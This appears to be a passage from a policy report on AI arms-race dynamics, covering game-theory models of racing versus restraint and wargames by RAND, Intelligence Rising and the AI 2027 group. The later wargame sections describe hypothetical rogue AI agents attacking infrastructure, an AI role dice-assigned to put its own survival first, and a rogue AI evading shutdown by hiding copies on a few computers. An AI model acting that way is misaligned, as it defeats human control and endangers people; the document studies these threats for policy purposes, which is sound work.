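Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column. Adding teams raises it here, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

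Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A leader that can see a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity, knowing everyone's capability is as risky as knowing only one's own up to μ = 1, and riskier above that. At lower enmity, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

These percentages cannot be used as forecasts because nobody can measure μ or e for real states. The result on information is weaker evidence than it seems against the openness that many strategists want, because teams in this model cannot make agreements and can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up. Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping a promise provide a different kind of information from a ranking of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries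 and merging projects, and they warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows when one government should race. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose winning is worth 1, a rival's win 0.2 and catastrophe 0. The government wins 60 per cent of the time if it races and 40 per cent if it shows restraint. Before any catastrophe, the two choices are worth

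racing: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

restraint: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

Now let r be the chance of catastrophe if the government races, whoever wins, and q the chance if it doesn't. Racing is the better choice when

(1 − r) × 0.68 > (1 − q) × 0.52

If restraint carries no risk, racing is the worse choice when r is above about 24 per cent. That threshold changes greatly under other assumptions.

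| Value of a rival's win | Risk under restraint | Racing is worse once its risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | about 24% |
| 0.8 | 0% | about 4% |
| 0.2 | 20%, because the rival races anyway | about 39% |
| 0.8 | 20%, because the rival races anyway | about 23% |

A government that could accept its rival's victory should stop racing at a much lower risk of losing control of AI than one that dreads that victory. If the rival will race regardless, holding back reduces the government's chance of winning and removes only part of the danger, so it has reason to tolerate more risk.

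Under the tool model, r and q are both zero. The advantage of racing is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This is positive whenever racing improves the odds and winning is better than losing, so the tool model always favours racing in this example. The example leaves out the cost of the race and the risk of war, which could count against racing even if every system obeyed its owner.

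Under the agent model, restraint is the better choice only if three conditions hold. Racing must add enough danger to outweigh the better odds of winning. Holding back must reduce that danger, either because the rival slows down too or because somebody uses the time to make the systems safer. And a rival's victory must be clearly better than catastrophe. An official who thought those two outcomes equally bad would keep racing until the risk of catastrophe reached 33 per cent, even if restraint carried no such risk.

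*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. On the figures above, such officials could be rational if they valued a rival's victory at 0.2 instead of 0.8.

The example depends on where a rival's win falls between catastrophe and victory. Here, a rival's win is 0.8 worse than winning and catastrophe is 1 worse, so the loss from catastrophe is only 1.25 times as large. Many people would say human extinction is far worse than foreign domination. If catastrophe is valued at −1 and the other values stay the same, the 24 per cent threshold falls to under 10 per cent. The physicist Arthur Compton held an extreme version of this view when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test might ignite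 the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 per cent as the risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. A 15 per cent risk would justify racing in the table's first row but rule it out in the second, so the level of risk officials say they would accept matters as much as the actual risk.

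### When both sides choose

The worked example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. People who favour racing often say "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

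Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when that description is correct. Two equal countries each choose steady or accelerated development. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A steady country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is below one half. Against a steady rival, accelerating gains

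(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and costs c. If the gain is greater, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is greater, they are in a coordination game, where steady development by both is also stable. With the worked example's values (A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.4) the gain is only 0.08, because a country that matches a steady rival still wins half the time. An expected loss above 0.08 would be enough to end the dilemma.

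But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is still the best reply in Abraham and colleagues' model. This follows partly from an assumption that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none. They acknowledge that results could change if two racers were more dangerous than one. They also extend the game over many rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Cooperation can then survive a large first-mover advantage if steady development yields higher returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Threats to retaliate later help less than in ordinary repeated games, because AGI ends the game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that cumulative risks, including misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

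In Roussel and colleagues' model, as in that of Armstrong's team, the danger depends on the winner's precautions, so one country can make the world safer by pausing alone. Each country chooses to race or pause. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if it raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas imply that a country will keep to a mutual pause if C is above about 1.6, but will pause while its rival races only if C is above about 8.9.

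Greater doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves the odds less. A smaller prize for winning also lowers them. The two countries race below the lower threshold and pause above the upper one. Between the thresholds, in what Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world, both countries want a mutual pause but neither will pause alone.

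When one country is ahead, the two may disagree about whether to race. Suppose C is 2 and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader should then pause and the laggard should race, whatever the other does, and the leader's chance of winning falls to about 62 per cent. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety, because the laggard's best opportunity comes when the leader slows down.

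Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 and includes open letters, the declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, new safety institutes and an order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. This evidence shows that governments were worried, but no government gave up a lead. The model also treats a country as a single rational player, though leaders who face an election every few years may care more about a quick success than about a distant catastrophe.

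### The argument in *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the premises used to justify racing make it self-defeating. Those premises, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

An advantage worth racing for would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A rival would therefore see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack and find none convincing. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might be secret, but that is unlikely at such a scale. Or rivals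 might hold off because they expect to win, but then they must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. Tighter security would make it harder for rivals to keep up by stealing the technology, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

The premises also imply that loss of control would be worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its owner too if it escaped. It could outclass every rival's AI only if its abilities improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Katzke and Futerman claim that anyone who believes in the decisive advantage should expect a higher risk than someone who doesn't, but they take no position on the overall probability.

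Even a well-controlled system could destroy what its builders wanted to protect, because the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. That would make a coup much easier. This danger exists under the tool model as well, and it is greater when the system is more obedient.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 2, and the restrained one gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs in reverse of the usual order, but their text makes the intention clear.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability z, restraint is the better choice when

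10z > 2z + 1 × (1 − z)

This holds once z is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, which explains why they think inspections could be far from perfect. But the conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident. Abraham's condition shows that the contest could even be a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who assumes a trust dilemma needs to defend the payoffs.

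Katzke and Futerman also give an example that weakens their own case. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would bring either American subjugation or loss of control. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because 10 is less than 20. It would stop only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification and mutual understanding could lower the estimate that far, so their case depends on how well verification works.

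They are optimistic about this because training superintelligence would require huge data centres that satellites can see, and because such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Such a project has also become harder to tell apart from civilian AI, since AI companies now use the models they sell to help develop the next ones.

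The risk of a preventive war may be smaller than *The Manhattan Trap* implies. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the programme, and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They still think a state might attack if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. But the scepticism that makes war less likely may also keep leaders from taking precautions against losing control of superintelligence.

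### The argument over unilateral restraint

Critics of a pause say that stopping alone is too risky for any one country. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made this argument in October 2025, after public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It warned that a pause by one country would give China an enormous advantage.

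Rendall and colleagues doubt that China's government is racing for superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to American sources, many in the technology industry. American policy doesn't fit an all-out race either, since Washington has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China under certain conditions. Alibaba's plan is evidence of the company's own ambition, though Beijing could have intentions it keeps quiet.

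In the worked example, the United States might reasonably accept a 39 per cent risk if China would race anyway, but closer to 24 per cent if China is not racing. If an American race would provoke a Chinese one, racing would also reduce America's chance of winning, which the example keeps fixed at 60 per cent.

Supporters of racing can reply that the most careful country should win, so it can use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's version of this plan assumes China would not attack first, that Washington could then impose a safety regime without unacceptable sacrifices, and that American leaders would want one. They find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

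*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven things a national project would have to do: keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid misaligned systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a seizure of power at home. If each had a 90 per cent chance of success and they were independent, the project would have about a 48 per cent chance of succeeding. They aren't independent, since a larger lead could help with several at once, but the calculation shows why confidence in each step doesn't justify confidence in the whole plan. The report favours an internationally coordinated halt, but acknowledges that this would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

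A country also has options between a full race and a full stop. Frelinger and Mueller would focus on avoiding disaster, without trying to win the race or slow it. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pay for safety research and share the results freely, even with China, because no state gains from a rival losing control of its AI. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

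Sharing safety research is the easiest kind of restraint to defend because it can reduce q, the risk that remains when the rival races. But when several countries can build superintelligence, the least cautious one may decide the outcome, and a published safety method helps only if that country uses it. Some methods could also help a rival build more capable systems, which would speed up the race.

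### Whether a state can prove it is holding back

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use a decisive lead to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Restraint in this sense is meant to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely, and does not involve slowing down.

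They give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. First, a penalty that looks large today may mean little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Second, the leaders who make a promise may change their minds or lose office before the country has the power to break it.

This rules out some of the usual ways to show good faith. A state can spend money or give something up to show that it is sincere, but an aggressive state would do the same, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. In Patell and Guest's formal model, such sunk costs therefore provide no information about a state's intentions. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from trampling. Losing public support probably isn't a large enough penalty, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an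 enemy.

Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements that would make the United States give up or risk something concrete. It could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if America attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that shut down important American assets after a first strike. They call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that Washington would accept them today.

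Some measures are available sooner. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. Developers could also train AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and, in the strongest version, to refuse to help attack it. A rival would be reassured only by a system that disobeyed some orders, but that would conflict with current American policy, because the Pentagon wants models it can put to any lawful use and the White House wants systems that respect the chain of command.

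A binding guarantee about how an AI system will behave would require solving part of the alignment problem, because users can still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. The guarantee would also have to carry over to every later system that the AI helped to build. Patell and Guest warn that making AI behaviour this permanent could prevent people from correcting a mistake. A guarantee meant to reassure rivals could therefore make loss of control more likely.

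Partial reassurance may still be enough to dissuade a rival from preventive war, because rivals are uncertain about more than American intentions. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then trample others. The rival's chance of being trampled is then 10 per cent, so a preventive war makes sense only if being trampled would be more than ten times as bad as the war. If American measures cut the 40 per cent chance to 20 per cent, being trampled would have to be more than 20 times as bad. Patell and Guest add that a promise may need to hold only until the rival catches up.

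A promise not to use superintelligence aggressively would not reassure a government that feared an American accident, because it has value only if the people making the promise can control the system. Under the agent model, a rival would want evidence about what the United States was building and how safely, and would want the same evidence before agreeing to slow its own development.

That evidence is difficult to provide. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would need to know that the AI systems it can see are safe and that no others are hidden. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse requests, so an inspection could soon be out of date. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power nationwide. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because the largest data centres are hard to hide. Both assessments could be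 right for different commitments, since it is easier to show that nobody is building an enormous new data centre than to show what existing ones are doing.

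## Wargames and crisis exercises

Game theorists have to assume how much a government fears a rival's victory. Wargames and crisis exercises replace that assumption with the judgment of players, many of them officials. The players' mistakes hurt nobody, so their choices are weak evidence of what a real government would do. Their discussions are more useful because they show what the choices depend on.

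Exercise designers choose a model of AI for all the players when they decide how the AI in the story behaves. They can script it to attack on its own or to obey whoever controls it, roll dice to determine whether it is safe, or ask a person to play it. Players' conclusions about AI therefore partly reflect the designers' choice. Designers have less control over how players treat each other, so the games are better evidence about racing, cheating and bargaining than about how AI would behave.

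### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, players practice responding to "artificial entities," one of the five problems on RAND's list. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each took two hours and required no preparation. Players took the roles of the National Security Council's principals (the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis), and a facilitator played the national security advisor. The players discussed options drawn up by their fictional staffs, then recommended a response. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like that of 2025.

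In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

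| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the last run. They included former deputy secretaries and people from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce.

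### Confronting China or cooperating with it

The players' main finding was that they could not choose a response until they knew who had attacked. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to deter it from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. They saw these responses as incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

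They therefore wanted the government to get much better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. A simple calculation shows what is at stake until it does. Suppose the culprit is either a rogue AI, with probability p, or China. Confronting China over an attack it did not make would do harm W, and cooperating with China after it had attacked would do harm G. Cooperation is the better choice when

pW > (1 − p)G

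If mistaken confrontation and mistaken cooperation are equally bad, players should cooperate with China once they think a rogue AI is more likely than not. If mistaken confrontation is four times as bad, because it could start a war between nuclear powers, a 20 per cent chance of a rogue AI is enough. An official who models AI purely as a tool puts that chance at zero, and so confronts China however bad a mistaken confrontation would be. In this kind of crisis, that decision could start a war with a country that the same AI agents were also attacking.

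The players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to act aggressively and accept disruption.

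However, the players doubted that the government could shut down only the riskiest machines. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made them, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines in case an attacker had compromised the software. Such a switch would not depend on the AI's cooperation. In two runs, players discussed security and civil rights concerns about putting these switches in so many products.

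By the second turn, the players were treating the AI as an agent rather than as faulty equipment. They wanted to understand its motives and psychology so they could communicate with it. They also wanted rules of engagement for this new kind of opponent and ways to capture and study copies of it. They considered counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

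In every run, at least some players argued that defending against such attacks would take more AI and wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. This is reasonable if people are too slow to defend networks by themselves. But a government that had just discovered agents it could not control would need a reason to trust the next ones, especially if it built them in a hurry.

### What the players' choices show

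The exercise does not show that officials would suspect an AI without being told. Players learn in the second turn that an AI is responsible, and RAND's outline of the first turn already mentions shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents, so players may have been prompted to suspect an AI from the start. The best evidence of how they model AI by default would be the number who blamed an AI before being told, but Smith and colleagues do not report it.

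The exercise also had no comparison group. If half the groups had been told that a Chinese military unit was running the agents, RAND could have separated the effect of a rogue AI from the effect of a very large cyberattack. Most of what the players asked for would be useful in either case, including backup systems for finance, food and health care. Only a few requests were specific to a rogue AI, such as the psychological analysis and a private channel to China for discussing the threat.

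Analysts outnumbered officials by 12 to 2 in the first run, 10 to 3 in the second and 11 to 1 in the third, so the results are good evidence of how people who study AI policy think. In the fourth run, every player was a current or former official. The need for China's cooperation against a rogue AI came up in all four runs, so it was not confined to groups made up mostly of analysts. The wish for communications that a rogue AI could not compromise came up in only one run.

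RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so a difference between two groups may not be due to the people in them. RAND funded the work with its own income and money from donors, some of whom also fund work on AI risk. One was Jaan Tallinn, who suggested hidden tripwires to Karnofsky in 2011. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

The larger limitation is that the crisis begins after people have lost control. Players didn't have to decide whether to build the agents, so the exercise can't show how much risk officials would accept to stay ahead of China. RAND plans further runs in which players may have better tools for attribution, stronger infrastructure or ready-made response plans. Those runs would test the preparations but still leave out the decision to race China to build the agents.

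### Exercises in which AI obeys its users

"Robot Insurgency" is one scenario in RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Rich Girven, of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about the first year of the series, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. In several of them, the problem is that AI does exactly what people ask.

In "Viral Uplift", one of a series of RAND exercises, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, causing a pandemic. Governments and armed groups then race to obtain similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs with 119 participants in *Infinite Potential*. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better monitoring for outbreaks, which would help against any dangerous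 virus, however it was made.

RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran a related exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played the cabinet of a government that had backed a fictional AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the cabinet could no longer control the danger by pressuring one company.

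Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) that the officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had funded a failure. Both problems would be at least as serious if the model had aims of its own, because the developer might not know about those aims and ministers would still be reluctant to act against a national champion.

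The US Army has used a tabletop exercise to find ways of giving AI agents more to do. According to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, participants had to develop agents to help defend the Army's networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said the lesson was that "speed wins, scale decides". Breaking Defense reports that he told reporters the command's biggest conclusion was that it had to "determine risk acceptance" for the use of agents. The military might let agents make high-stakes decisions now reserved for people if a cyber threat was fast and serious enough. Eubank treated the acceptable level of risk as an open question, whereas Hegseth's memo had settled it for every system.

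### "Two Moonshots" and the decision to race

RAND's "Two Moonshots" deals more directly with the choice between racing and restraint. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support. No AI acts on its own in either turn, and the published outline leaves open whether AGI would obey its makers.

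The players therefore had to rely on their own assumptions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Since all the players had the same facts, this is better evidence than "Robot Insurgency" that a person's model of AI affects their advice on racing.

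It is still fairly weak evidence of causation. The summary of the six runs omits how many players took each side, and players gave their beliefs and recommendations in the same discussion. Someone who already wanted to confront China could have played down the danger of AI to support that view.

Players also disagreed about whether AGI would bring a first-mover advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

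Players often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or classified data for American AI companies. They also recognised that they couldn't easily judge whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company had built AGI, so a government in their position could start a race in response to an exaggerated claim.

### How players raced in Intelligence Rising

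RAND's players advise a president but never find out whether the advice worked. Academics in Britain and the United States developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which players compete over several turns and see the consequences of their choices. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a typical game lasts four to five hours and has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024.

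Each turn represents about two years. Every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", and can keep some of these choices secret. The tree ends in what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either AGI, which the game defines as an agent that pursues goals, or a collection of AI services that together can do as much. The game therefore includes both sides of the 2012 debate about tool AI.

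Nobody plays the AI, and it never plots against anyone. When a team deploys its most advanced system, a dice roll determines whether that system is safe. The rules treat loss of control as a hazard that precautions can reduce, much as Armstrong and colleagues do in their formal model.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, while putting most of their own research into capability. Near the end, they either hurried to add the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its system the option of waiting, but according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

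These players knew about the danger. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their choices suggest that knowing about the risk is not enough to make a team stop when it is close to winning. But a game also encourages recklessness, because the session is nearly over, waiting may mean losing, and an unsafe system kills no real people. Real leaders would have much more to lose, though they would face similar pressure from a rival.

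Several teams often reached the top of the tree in the final turn. Each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe. One unsafe system was enough for a bad ending, so a team that was careful with its own AI reduced only one of the risks it faced. If each system has a five-in-six chance of being safe (an illustrative figure, not the game's) and the rolls are independent, the chance that all are safe falls from 83 per cent with one system to 58 per cent with three.

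Some games became violent before anyone rolled for safety. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman predict in *The Manhattan Trap*. The attackers usually used cyberattacks or military force, and a few games included nuclear weapons. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and teams that had led for hours sometimes discovered near the end that a rival had copied their work.

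### What happened to agreements

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then privately asked each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not. Verification affected how easily teams could cheat. Talks that began in the last turns rarely satisfied both countries.

Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that coordination between states and a pause before AGI often led to better endings. This fits the finding that no team delayed deployment, because the successful pauses came before anyone had a finished system to give up. The researchers add that such caution may be less realistic than the rest of the game. Even after a successful agreement, the ending usually depended on a dice roll, since a treaty can give safety researchers more time but can't guarantee that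 their research works.

Running the games also made the facilitators more worried that an AI race would lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. As in the previous section's worked example, a government that can accept a rival's victory should tolerate much less danger. A guarantee of independence could therefore reduce the pressure to race even if nobody learned anything new about alignment.

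The games are less informative about China. Players portrayed its government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but most games took place in Britain, the United States and other Western countries, and the players were acting out what they imagined Chinese leaders would do.

The evidence has other weaknesses, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account relies on memory. They also built some of the results into the rules, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. In the game, companies outrun governments unless the government teams act early. The designers also made progress faster than they expected it to be, although they say the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. The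 refusals to delay are stronger evidence, because the rules allowed delay and the facilitators offered it.

### A person plays the AI

In the game based on AI 2027, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a player takes the role of the AI. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The group has run it more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. In other simulated crises, researchers have had language models play governments.

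In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people, including a president and a chief of staff. Dice determined the AI's values. It was not evil, but it had to choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable every round.

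This game makes the fullest use of the agent model of any exercise described here, because the AI can make plans and respond to what people do. The dice also make it more realistic, because the AI can turn out to be well aligned and the other players have to decide how far to trust it without knowing its values. That puts them much closer to a real government's position than a script that reveals a rogue AI in the second turn would.

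According to the wargame's designers, most games end with superintelligence, which does not always follow human intentions. Every game includes cyberattacks. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. Because the share of games with a misaligned AI depends on dice rolls, it is not evidence of how likely misalignment is.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a game in Washington in which the players, who included former senior officials, lost to a rogue AI despite doing what many safety advocates recommend. It was obvious to everyone that the AI had gone rogue, and the players got every country to unplug its servers. But this took a few months, and by then a copy of the AI was hiding on a few computers. When the game ended, the players largely agreed that the AI would find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone.

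They had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to fight it. Some "Robot Insurgency" players wanted to keep developing AI for defence instead. Neither group could test its plan, so the games don't show which is better. They do suggest that a government should decide before a crisis which systems it would keep running and why it trusts them.

The players decided the defeat in Washington by judgment rather than calculation. They assumed that a superintelligence on a handful of computers would outwit everyone, possibly by a method no person would think of. That assumption implies that one surviving copy is fatal. But Adler points out that a human player can't invent the plans a real superintelligence would. The game may therefore understate what the AI would try and overstate how often it would succeed.

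### Ottawa's five scenarios

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed possible futures for 2030. The workshop is useful because its scenarios differed in control of AI, as well as in how fast AI improves and how many developers lead the field. Participants did not compete, so it provides no evidence about racing.

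Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), set out the results. They use "ASI", for artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario | Can people control the AI? | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | More reliably than today | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious precipice: advanced AI short of AGI | Mostly | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
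| Hypercompetition: two or more ASIs | Yes | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower: one ASI | Yes | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI: one or more | No | The end of humanity | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The last three scenarios all involve superintelligence, and the advice depends on who has it and whether they control it. Most national strategies rest on one assumption about control and don't mention the others, while the workshop's participants had to consider several side by side.

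A government can't choose its scenario, though, and may not learn which one it is in until someone has built the system. Building first makes sense in the hyperpower scenario but is the worst possible choice in the rogue one.

Given this uncertainty, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until the global risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate and qualified process. They also suggest agreed limits on AI in military decisions and, as a possible addition, predictable rules for sabotage and retaliation, which resemble MAIM. This is one of the most cautious positions to come out of an event that a government helped to host, but the final report does not necessarily represent the views of the participants or their organisations, and it is not Canadian policy. Evaluators would also have the difficult task of judging whether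 people could control a superintelligence before one existed to test.

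## What national security officials say about the risk

Cass-Beggs and da Mota left open how much risk from AI would be tolerable. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American national security professionals how much they would accept. The researchers work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which also produced the seven indicators of loss of control, and at the Forecasting Research Institute. Most respondents expected AGI by 2035, and the typical respondent saw a one-in-three chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. But they most often named an adversary's misuse of AI as a threat.

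### Who answered

IST collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said her organisation had previously found this group very hard to reach.

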